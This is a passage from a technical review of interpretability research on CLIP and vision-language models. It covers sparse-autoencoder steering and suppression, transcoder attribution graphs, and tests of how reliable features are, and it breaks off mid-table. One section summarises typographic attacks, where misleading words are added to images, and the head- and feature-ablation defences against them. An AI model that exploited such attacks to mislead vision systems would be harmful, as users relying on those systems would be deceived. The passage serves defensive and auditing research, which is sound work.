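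Joseph and colleagues also steered single neurons. They sampled a quarter of the SAE's features (about 12,000) and a quarter of the neurons (192). The features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the neurons to about 50. The average neuron therefore reached more words than the average feature, and the SAE's advantage is that it offers many more things to steer.

The researchers set the steering strength to 150 because larger values had no further effect. At this strength, many features had weak or scattered effects. One explanation they offer is that these features work only together with others, so raising one alone pushes the activations outside their normal range. Steerability therefore measures what a feature can do when it is artificially raised, which may differ from what it does on an ordinary photograph.

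### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds

Suppression is closer to what an auditor needs, because it tests whether CLIP does better without a suspected cue. On CelebA, the task was to classify gender and the spurious cue was blond hair. Joseph and colleagues set to zero every feature whose average activation was higher on blond people than on others by at least $\tau$, a threshold they chose on separate validation images. On Waterbirds, they did the same for the background.

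On CelebA, suppressing features in layer 7 or 8 (numbered from 0 to 11) raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 77.78% to 81.11%. Suppressing random features left it at 77.78% in every layer, and suppressing neurons chosen by the same rule never raised it above 78.89%. CLIP classified only six more photographs correctly, since the figures move in steps of 0.56 points, which implies a group of 180. The researchers also report the best of up to five SAEs for each layer, so an auditor with one SAE should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

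On Waterbirds, the best result came from layer 2, where worst-group accuracy rose from 22.43% to 24.61%. Gandelsman and colleagues had gained about 25 points on the same dataset by ablating attention heads, though in a larger CLIP model.

Both gains grew when the researchers let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4%. Worst-group accuracy then reached 86.67% on CelebA, at layer 9, and 36.6% on Waterbirds, at layer 5. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are easiest to isolate in early layers, before they mix with other features, while localised cues such as hair are easiest to isolate in later layers. The results fit this idea, but two datasets are too few to establish it. The paper's abstract describes the best layers as middle layers, but layer 2 is an early one.

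### Defences against typographic attacks

Typographic attacks give a cleaner test, because researchers can add a word to any image and know exactly what changed. Joseph and colleagues selected features by comparing their activations on images from 100 ImageNet classes with and without an added word. They added features with similar directions, then suppressed all 495, about 1% of the total. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 66% to 72% on the RTA-100 dataset, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on a dataset by Materzyńska and colleagues. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points.

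On its own, the method beat the earlier defence, Defense-Prefix, only on PAINT and only by one point, although the researchers claim state-of-the-art performance in the abstract. Defense-Prefix inserts a learned token before the class name in the caption and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Combining the two gave 88% on the Materzyńska dataset, better than either alone. The researchers tried typographic suppression only in the last layer, so their results don't show where in CLIP it works best.

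Later defences act on attention heads. Dyslexify, published at ICLR 2026, uses attention patterns and a step-by-step search to find heads that pass information about written words to the class token. In those heads, it makes the class token attend to itself instead of to the image patches, which blocks that information.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, use the same intervention but find the heads differently. They add words to 1,280 images, so they know which patches contain text, and draw random directions in each head's output space. Let $A_j$ be the attention a token gives to patch $j$, $V_j$ how far that patch's contribution points along a random direction, and $F$ the head's total output along it. The effect of slightly raising the attention score $s_j$ is

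$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

A patch scores highly if the head attends to it and it carries more of the direction than the head's output does. Liu and colleagues average the positive scores over text patches and over other patches, then compute the text share. They average this share over many random directions and flag heads whose average is more than one standard deviation above the others in their layer. The search needs no SAE and took less than a minute on one GPU for each of five CLIP models.

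The table shows accuracy on attacked images, averaged over the five models.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Materzyńska | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, as first reported | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

The rerun gave Dyslexify only 0.1% of ImageNet's training images, the same data the new method used. Against the figures Dyslexify originally reported, the new method's average lead on these datasets shrinks from 6.8 points to 4.6, and Dyslexify does better on all but one of them for ViT-L/14. Both comparisons come from a competing method's paper. Still, all of these defences help, and the head-based ones are strong evidence that a small part of the encoder is responsible for much of the attack's effect. In ViT-H/14,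 intervening on 15 heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%, and intervening on only four raised it to 66.5%.

Generative models benefited much less. Liu and colleagues zeroed the flagged heads in the image encoders of seven VLMs, then asked the models multiple-choice questions about images with misleading words. Average accuracy rose by between 0.01 points (InternVL3.5-14B) and 1.73 points (Gemma3-4B). The researchers call these gains substantial in their abstract. These encoders often have no class token, so the researchers searched for heads using the first image token instead. The language model also receives every patch, so it may have other ways to read the word.

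By stopping a model from reading misleading labels, these defences may also make it worse at reading road signs or product names. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, but recognising an ImageNet object seldom requires reading, so an auditor would have to test reading separately.

### From encoder features to a generated answer

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA's answers by changing sparse features in its CLIP encoder, without modifying the language model. An auditor usually works backward from a wrong answer to find the features responsible.

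*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for switching features off and tracing their effects. It applies a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to the image patches in a CLIP ViT-L encoder. As the language model writes each token of its answer, the tool averages that token's attention to each patch over all layers and heads. It then weights the feature activations by this attention, so features in the regions the token attends to rank higher.

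For each answer token, the tool keeps the 20 highest-ranked features and groups those that rise and fall together across the answer. The user can then ablate a whole group. Lim and colleagues note that if someone ablates only one feature, the concept can reappear through a related one. In one generated caption with four topics, ablating the group for a topic removed that part of the caption and left the rest intact.

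The paper presents three cases in which LLaVA-Next-8B gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Two use images from MMVP, a test set designed to expose weaknesses in image encoders.

- Asked whether a cup was on a surface or a hand, the model answered "on a surface", although features for knitted gloves were active. When the researchers reworded the question to mention "a hand with a mitten", it answered correctly.
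- Asked whether an elderly person with a walker was sitting or standing, the model answered "sitting". Features for a wheelchair and for sitting were active, and ablating them changed the answer to "standing".
- Shown the well-known duck-rabbit illusion, the model described a duck, although rabbit features were also active. Ablating the duck features and raising the rabbit ones made it describe a rabbit.

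The glove case involved no ablation, and the new question may have hinted at the answer. Asking about a mitten when the cup really was on a table would have been a useful control. The walker case is better evidence because the edit changed the answer while the question stayed the same, but ablating "sitting" might also produce "standing" for someone who really is sitting. In the illusion, the researchers combined two edits, so the result doesn't show whether removing the duck alone would have been enough. Three chosen cases also can't show how often any of these failures occurs.

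The attention weights are only a way of choosing candidates. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture how the language model transforms image tokens as it produces the answer.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

To follow that transformation, researchers use *transcoders*. An SAE rebuilds an activation from sparse features, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. With $x$ as the input, it is trained so that

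$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

where $z(x)$ contains a few active features. The features therefore describe what the layer does to its input. If a transcoder replaces every MLP, the auditor can trace how a feature in one layer contributes to features in later ones.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, did this for the 34 language-model layers of Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model from Google. For one image and prompt, they build an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are input tokens, active features and possible next tokens. The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

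$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; d_s^\top J\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and $J$ describes how the layers in between carry the signal. Suppose $s$ has activation 2 and the rest of the product is 0.4. Then $s$ contributes 0.8 to $t$. If the only other contribution is −0.3 from another feature, the input to $t$ is 0.5.

The contributions add up exactly because the method freezes the attention patterns and other non-linear steps at their values for that prompt. Freezing them also means the graph can't show why a word attended to one part of the image instead of another. The transcoders miss part of each MLP's output, which the graph represents with *error nodes*. A large contribution from an error node would mean that the graph leaves much of the answer unexplained.

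### Circuits in Gemma 3

Researchers then group features with similar roles into a simplified diagram called a circuit. For the prompt "This is the planet" and a picture of Mars, Yang and colleagues found that features for planets in general led to a feature for Mars. They suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and activated features taken from the circuit for a picture of Earth. This switched later features and the final answer to Earth. The Mars picture also activated features for space shuttles, although it showed none.

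A more useful case for an audit was a hand with six fingers, which the model described as having five. The graph contained a direct path from the image, through features for a hand and the number five, to the answer. The score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 1 and 7. Yang and colleagues say in their summary that the visual features for "6" were suppressed, but their detailed analysis reports no feature for six in the graph. They suggest that either the encoder did not represent the extra finger strongly enough or the language model did not use that information. The graph alone can't show which explanation is correct, because it omits weak contributions and the transcoders may never have learned a feature for six.

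Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and verbal meaning appear only from around layer 20. This seems to conflict with the LatentLens finding that image tokens in early layers already resembled words in context. The two studies used different models and definitions of a match, so they may be measuring different things.

The Earth experiment supports the Mars circuit, but the causal evidence is limited overall. The researchers judged the interventions by inspecting outputs for selected examples, and they used a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs. A circuit that works in this replacement model could matter less in the original. Computing feature activations for one graph also took about 20 hours on a high-end GPU, not including the time needed to interpret them.

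### Grounding and hallucination

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) compares transcoders and SAEs trained on the same Gemma model, with 40,960 features per layer. The researchers used each to rank image patches by how much they mattered for a word in a caption, then removed the top ten and measured how the word's probability changed. In the examples shown, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the probability more than removing the SAE's. The paper gives no average over a test set, so it is unclear how general this advantage is.

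They also paired pictures with questions that don't depend on them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" For these questions, removing the patches the transcoders ranked highest had almost no effect. This is a sensible check because some patches will rank highest even when the image is irrelevant.

To study hallucinations, the researchers traced graphs for 150 of Gemma's answers. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of these as hallucinated and 50 as correct. They gave a simple classifier five measurements of each graph, such as how many tokens its paths spanned and how evenly activation was spread over the features. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68% of the time. Random guessing scored 0.55 in their test, though it would average 0.5 over many tests.

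The paths spanned 69.6 tokens on average for correct answers and 64.5 for hallucinated ones. This difference could reflect how the model computes a hallucination, or just shorter questions or answers. The researchers did not compare their classifier with one that uses only the model's outputs, and they do not claim that theirs would perform better. Auditors therefore have little reason yet to prefer it to simpler checks.

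The same study found that only 4 of the 40,960 features were active for exactly one token. Requiring this is a very strict test of monosemanticity, since a good "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy". However, 45 features were active for all 2,413 tokens analyzed, so they can't represent any one concept.

### Influential tokens outside the object

It is tempting to assume that if a question concerns one object, the image tokens that affect the answer will be the ones covering it. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested this by *causal tracing*. They corrupted an image, restored one token's activation at one layer from the clean image and measured how much of the original score came back:

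$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the match between image and caption falls from 0.30 to 0.20 under corruption and restoring one token brings it to 0.27, then $\Gamma$, the share of the drop recovered, is 0.7. Over 100 samples in CLIP, the correlation between $\Gamma$ and the overlap of the token's patch with a box around the object was only 0.062. Across six generative VLMs and two kinds of corruption, it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

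The overlap measure exaggerates the mismatch. It divides the area that the patch and box share by the total area the two cover, so a patch completely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 0.05. In the paper's main example, a token with a $\Gamma$ of 0.718 had an overlap of 0.049, so it may well have been on the object. Measuring what share of each patch falls inside the box would have been fairer.

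Some highly influential tokens had no overlap, and the finding stands for these, but it doesn't show that the model was using the background. Attention mixes information between patches, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that vision transformers reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image. By a late layer, a token from a patch of sky may carry information about the person below it. Auditors should be careful with heatmaps of influential tokens, especially from late layers. Editing the sky in the original image is a better test of whether the model relies on it.

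### Prompts that change the image's representation

An image's representation can also depend on the question. In most generative models, each token can attend only to earlier ones, so text placed before an image can change the image tokens inside the language model. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) studies this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, using pictures of simple coloured shapes.

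Researchers trained linear probes to tell from an object's image tokens whether the prompt was asking about that object. For Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance when the preceding text was empty or only described the objects, so the probes were detecting an effect of the question.

To test whether the model uses this information, Song and colleagues gave it the same image with two questions, one for which a given object was relevant and one for which it wasn't. They subtracted the object's activations under the second question from those under the first, then averaged these differences to get a direction for "the question is about this object". In a picture with one green shape, adding this direction to the activations for a blue cross made the model count two green shapes. Among questions the model had answered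 correctly, such edits changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting cases and nearly all cases in the two other tasks. Random directions of the same size worked less often. Directions from one task usually worked on another, and directions from the simple shapes also worked on photographs.

Asking the model to focus on an object's shape also strengthened the directions for shape in the image tokens, and asking about colour strengthened those for colour.

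A feature's activation inside the language model may therefore depend on the prompt. A feature that looks weak under "Describe this image" could be strong under the question a user asks, so the auditor should record activations with realistic prompts in their usual order. Features in a separate image encoder don't vary with the prompt because the encoder never receives the text, so an auditor who studies only the encoder would miss the effect.

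### What an intervention leaves open

If two runs differ only in an edit to an activation, that edit caused any difference in their outputs. The result applies only to that edit, in that model, on the inputs tested. The feature's label may still be wrong, as in the dog-and-leash example.

An edit can also have side effects that the chosen measure misses, as the typographic defences show. Auditors should test overall accuracy and the abilities that the suppressed feature might support. They should also ablate random features of similar strength, since almost any large enough edit will change something.

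A lack of effect is harder to interpret, as the self-repair in CLIP showed. One feature can also compensate for the loss of another. Suppose an answer depends on the larger of two features, with activations of 3.0 and 2.9. Ablating the first lowers the result by only 0.1, and ablating the second changes nothing, yet ablating both lowers it by 3.0. Ablating groups of related features reduces this risk but requires finding every feature in the group. The same ablation may or may not work with a second, separately trained SAE.

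Edits can also produce activations that the model never produces on its own. Setting one sparse feature to zero is fairly safe, because most features are zero on most images. Zeroing a whole attention head or raising a feature to 150 is riskier, and the model's response may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Replacing an activation with its average, or with its value from another real image, keeps each edited value realistic. The combination can still be unnatural, as when an edit mixes features from a picture of Earth with the remaining features of a picture of Mars.

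## Tests of whether sparse features can be trusted

An auditor who relies on sparse features may mislabel one, miss a concept that no feature represents reliably, or report a finding that disappears when someone trains another SAE. Researchers have tested for all three problems, but some of the most informative tests use text models, so it is less certain how far their results apply to images.

### Predicting activations from a label

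A good label should let someone predict when the feature will fire. The *autointerpretability score*, developed for language models, measures how well a label does this. A language model labels the feature, then the same model or another one uses the label to predict activations on new text. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the method to images.

The language models in their pipeline read only text, so they divide each image into a four-by-four grid and have LLaVA-1.5 write a caption for each square. They then take the ten images that activate a feature most. A Gemma model receives the captions from five of these images, with the feature's activation on each square scaled from 0 to 10, and writes one sentence naming the concept. Next, it receives that sentence and the captions from ten other images, of which five activate the feature strongly and five are random. From these it predicts the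 activation on each of the 160 squares. With $a_i$ for the true activation on square $i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ for the prediction, the score is their correlation:

$$\mathrm{AIS} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers shuffled the captions for one SAE's features, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions describe.

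A high score doesn't guarantee a complete label. Gemma labeled one feature as responding to green vegetation, and the label scored 0.76. But the caption for one of the squares the label was based on mentioned only sky and clouds, and the feature's activation there was 6, as high as for a leaf and higher than for a grassy field. The feature may respond to something besides vegetation, or the caption may have left something out.

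Chiaburu and colleagues also compared Gemma with people. Sixteen participants gave usable answers about two features, one for branches and one for water. They named each concept from five images, then predicted its activation on ten more. Over the 14 images on which the feature was active, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This modestly supports the method, but both features were easy to name, so the study can't show whether the score separates clear features from muddled ones.

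A low score is also ambiguous because the feature, the caption or the language model could be at fault. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) raises the same objection to scores for text features. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) criticizes another shortcut, arguing that a label's CLIP similarity does not measure whether the label describes the concept faithfully.

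### Disagreement between measures

If several measures of interpretability agreed, an auditor could use the one that takes the least work. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether such measures agree on 27 SAEs, covering every combination of three SAE types, three image encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer) and three datasets. One type, the matching-pursuit SAE, selects features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

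The table gives the range of average results for each type. Coherence is the largest cosine similarity between any two feature directions in an SAE, so a low value means that no two directions are similar.

| SAE type | Features active per patch | Variance explained | Coherence | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 50% | 93–99% | 0.21–0.31 | 0.003–0.106 | 0.15–0.35 |
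| Top-k | about 20% | 90–99% | 0.75–1.00 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.28–0.43 |

Good reconstruction did not ensure good labels. On SigLIP vectors for photographs of birds, the ReLU and top-k SAEs both explained about 99% of the variance, but their autointerpretability scores were 0.35 and 0.15, respectively.

The researchers also measured how far feature directions lie from real patch vectors and how many pairs of features ever occur together. They conclude that the established measures correlate neither with one another nor with the researchers' own score, except for strong correlations among sparsity, coherence and distance from real vectors. Two of these three correlations were the opposite of what was expected. For example, under the linear representation hypothesis, sparse features should occur together with nearly perpendicular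 directions, but the sparser SAEs had more similar directions.

The experiments may exaggerate the disagreement. The ReLU SAEs had about 6,000 active features per patch, far more than the 384 or 768 numbers in the vector they were rebuilding, so they were hardly sparse. Their coherence was 0.2111 in all six experiments with SigLIP and the standard transformer, whatever the dataset. Training would normally change this value, so the feature directions had probably barely moved from a shared random starting point.

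The monosemanticity scores, which measure how alike a feature's images are, are also problematic. Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula that divides by the number of image pairs, which penalises features that are active on few images. As expected, the densest SAE scored highest and the sparsest lowest in all nine combinations of encoder and dataset. The lack of correlation between these scores and autointerpretability is therefore weak evidence about the version that divides by the total weight.

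The formula may also explain why the two scores led to opposite conclusions about whether SAEs help. On bird photographs, an SAE's features had a higher autointerpretability score than the neurons in DINOv2's final layer (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 against 0.060).

### Tests against human annotations

A more direct test compares features with concepts that people have marked in the images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as belly pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

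They treat a feature as either on or off for each image and measure its match with a concept by the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of images where both the feature and the concept are present, $FP$ the number where only the feature is present, and $FN$ the number where only the concept is present. If ten photographs show a striped belly and a feature fires on five of them and on nothing else, its F1 score is 0.67. If a second feature fires on four of the other five and on one bird without stripes, the two features together have an F1 score of 0.90.

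Because an SAE can split a concept in this way, Klotz and colleagues match each concept with up to three features. They choose the best feature, set aside the images it covers, then choose the best feature for the remaining images, stopping early if the overall F1 score no longer improves. These groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features did.

A feature can match "striped belly" only because it detects a species that usually has one. To check for this, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping the rest of the bird, its pose and the background the same. For COCO, they removed one kind of object from each scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

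If the labels are right, the features matched to the added attribute should switch on and those matched to the removed one should switch off. The test score is

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in the share of images on which at least one matched feature is active. Suppose the features for spots go from firing on 10% of images to 70%, and those for a solid breast go from 80% to 50%. The score is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, out of a maximum of 2.

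Trained SAEs scored well above an untrained SAE and random activations on both the matching and editing tests, and these two controls scored near zero on the editing test. The average monosemanticity score was nearly the same for all three. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on a measure of whether an SAE keeps similar images close together.

All the SAEs matched the annotations much less closely than linear probes trained for each attribute did. CLIP's vectors therefore contained information about attributes that no small group of SAE features captured. An encoder may represent a concept even if an auditor finds no feature for it, so the auditor should train a probe if labels are available.

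Larger SAEs often matched the annotations better but scored worse on editing. On the bird photographs, top-k SAEs matched the annotations better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their editing score peaked early and then dropped sharply. The editing score also declined at the larger sizes for most SAE types trained on COCO. When an SAE has more features, one of them is more likely to fit the annotations by coincidence, which would give an auditor a wrong label. The largest SAE in the study had 4,096 features, while the audits of CLIP used 30,000 or more, so it is unclear how bad the problem becomes at that size.

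### Comparison with random baselines

Interpretability scores mean little if an SAE that has learned almost nothing can match them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on text models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. They compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had part of the SAE fixed at random values. One version kept the feature directions random. Another kept the encoder weights random, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the feature directions. A third let each feature direction move, but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

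The restricted SAEs did surprisingly well on several tests. The third version had an average autointerpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. (In this study, the score is the accuracy of predicting whether a feature fires, so 0.5 is chance.) In one comparison that used the single best feature to detect a concept such as sentiment, SAEs with random directions matched fully trained ones at 70% accuracy. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

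Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this holds mainly for the version with partly free directions. Requiring each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point leaves a lot of room for learning, since even a direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The stricter versions explained only about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training, and SAEs with random directions were clearly worse at editing specific facts. The results are a good reason to distrust high scores reported without a baseline, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing.

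The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. A top-k SAE recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. If vision SAEs behave the same way, they are most likely to miss the rare cues that an audit often looks for, and auditors won't be able to tell from the explained variance.

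### Features that fail to fire

The images or texts that activate a feature can all fit its label even if many others that fit equally well do not activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this problem in text. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it.

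Most features in the Gemma 2 SAE were fairly sensitive. Of 1,347 features with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Flaws in the new passages do not seem to explain these failures. People judged 62 passages that had failed to activate the relevant feature and rated 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

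These failures affect only about 6% of highly interpretable features, but the sample probably understates the problem because the researchers kept only 2,061 of 10,000 features, discarding those that rarely fired and those that stopped firing on shortened passages. Sensitivity also fell on average as SAEs became wider. One known cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general mathematics feature does not fire on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead.

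The same could happen with a feature for medical equipment that doesn't activate on images of ventilators. An auditor who used it to count images containing medical equipment would undercount them, and ablating the feature would leave the model's response to ventilators unchanged. Examining the images that activate the feature most wouldn't reveal either error. The F1 score that Klotz and colleagues use penalises such misses, but only for concepts that someone has annotated.

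### Where a feature fires and what causes it

Many labels for patch-level features depend on where in the image the feature is active. This can mislead because attention moves information between patches. Leaving out details such as rescaling, a patch vector $h_i$ after one attention head is

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\, V h_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ and the matrix $V$ determines what information moves. Suppose a feature detects something in patch $j$ that would add 3 to its activation at full attention. If a patch of empty floor gives patch $j$ an attention weight of 0.6, the feature gains 1.8 on the floor. If patch $j$ gives itself a weight of only 0.2, the feature gains 0.6 there. The feature could then be most active on the floor, even though removing the floor's own content would change nothing.

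Han and colleagues found a similar case in CLIP. A feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but it depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. They find such causes by using attribution to trace the feature's activation back through the encoder to the image patches.

Researchers tested the attribution method by starting from a blank image and adding patches back in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when attribution determined the order than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. They then reviewed 100 features in each layer by hand. The strongest activation was rarely far from its cause in early layers, but by layer 22 it was far from its cause for about 14% of features. The judgement was subjective, and the partly blank images are unnatural, so the percentage is only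 a rough guide.

An auditor who looks only at the active patch might label the "Despair" feature "floor". The autointerpretability method for images could produce the same mistaken label, because it pairs each activation with a caption of the square where it occurs. To check the label, the auditor could cover the pills, then the floor, and measure the feature's activation each time.

### Repeating an ablation with another SAE

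Papadimitriou and colleagues compared feature directions and showed that rarely active features often do not reappear in an SAE retrained from another random seed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) later tested whether ablating the matching feature in the retrained SAE has the same effect on the encoder as ablating the original.

Li trained five SAEs on each of several layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP, sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched every one to a feature in each of the other four by the similarity of their directions. For each pair, he ablated one feature and then, separately, the other. If $\delta$ is the change in the encoder's output from the first ablation and $\delta'$ the change from the second, the error over a set of images is

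$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning the two effects differ by no more than half the size of the first.

| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

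In an earlier trial with 6,144 features on layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed. Halving the number of features raised the share to 70%, while moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. Smaller SAEs may give more repeatable findings, though Li tested only one reduction in size. Splitting does not seem to explain many of the failures, since replacing the matched feature with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features raised the number of passing pairs by only 3–13%.

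No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. These are weak controls, because ablating two unrelated directions is very unlikely to have the same effect. A stronger control used SAEs trained on random vectors with the same overall correlations as the real vectors, and only one of 5,120 such pairs passed.

Similar directions were not enough. Two features can point the same way but fire on different patches. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the corresponding error is

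$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across patches, and $r$ is the overall size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. With $r = 1$ and $c = 0.95$, the error is 0.20 if $\rho$ is also 0.95 but 0.67 if $\rho$ is 0.7. Predicting a pass whenever this value was at most 0.25 gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The check takes about a hundredth of a second per pair, so an auditor with a second SAE has little reason to skip it.

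After a failed match, the auditor can still report that the first ablation changed the encoder's output, but should describe this as the effect of removing a particular direction from particular patches, not yet as the discovery of a feature of the encoder. Li could not test whether labels also carry over, because fewer than one feature in ten could be named using COCO's object annotations.

### Evidence that the features are useful

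Several other results support trusting sparse features. In the tests with edited images, trained SAEs responded to the right attributes far more often than the controls did. The evidence from text models is also less negative than the random baselines alone suggest. In Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-1B generally scored much higher than SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy.

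Sparse features have also helped to steer LLaVA's answers, defend CLIP against typographic attacks and find the colour cue in the melanoma classifier. None of these results requires every feature to have a correct label.

It is harder to show that an auditor needs an SAE to get such results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) found that SAEs looked promising for detecting spurious correlations in text data, but simple methods without an SAE did about as well. The comparisons with neurons on CelebA and with attention heads on Waterbirds don't settle whether an SAE is needed for vision either.

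## Visual information that is encoded but not used in the answer

A model's activations sometimes contain visual information that its answer does not reflect. When shown the duck-rabbit illusion, for example, LLaVA-Next described only a duck, although rabbit features were also active. Such gaps, which researchers usually look for with linear probes, could indicate hidden capabilities. Several recent studies report large gaps between what probes recover and what models answer, but most of their evidence does not show that a model has a hidden capability.

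### Judging the slant of a surface

The widest gap comes from a simple visual task in *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026), which uses generated pictures of folded surfaces covered in polka dots. In each picture, two flat surfaces meet in either a ridge that points towards the viewer or a valley that points away. The pictures have no shading or outlines, so the only clue to the slant is how the dots change in size and shape.

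The researchers varied the fold, the field of view $F$ (how wide an angle the picture covers) and the *optical slant* $\sigma$, which corresponds directly to the change in the dots. The models had to estimate the *physical slant* $\rho$, the angle at which the surfaces really tilt:

$$\rho = \sigma - \frac{F}{4} \ \text{ for a ridge}, \qquad \rho = \sigma + \frac{F}{4} \ \text{ for a valley}$$

With an optical slant of 45° and a field of view of 40°, the physical slant is 35° for a ridge and 55° for a valley. The dots' distortion is therefore not enough to answer the question.

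Six families of open VLMs did badly, with median errors above 40°, about what a model would get by always answering 0°. Their answers hardly depended on the picture and clustered on a few values, most commonly 0°, 45° and −45° (negative angles are valleys). Neither more detailed prompts nor four labelled examples helped. Twelve newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45° for 301 of the 400 test pictures.

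When the researchers asked only whether the fold was a ridge or a valley, the open models were right about half the time, which is chance. This weakens one explanation the researchers suggest, that language models struggle to express a continuous quantity because they write numbers one token at a time, since this question needs only a one-word answer.

### Slant in the visual tokens

Zhang and colleagues then probed Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For each picture, they averaged the 64 visual tokens that enter the language model into one vector. They trained linear regressions on 2,000 pictures and tested them on the other 400, measuring

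$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The table also gives results for earlier points in the image encoder.

| Where the probe reads | Optical slant ($R^2$) | Physical slant ($R^2$) | Field of view ($R^2$) | Ridge or valley (accuracy) |
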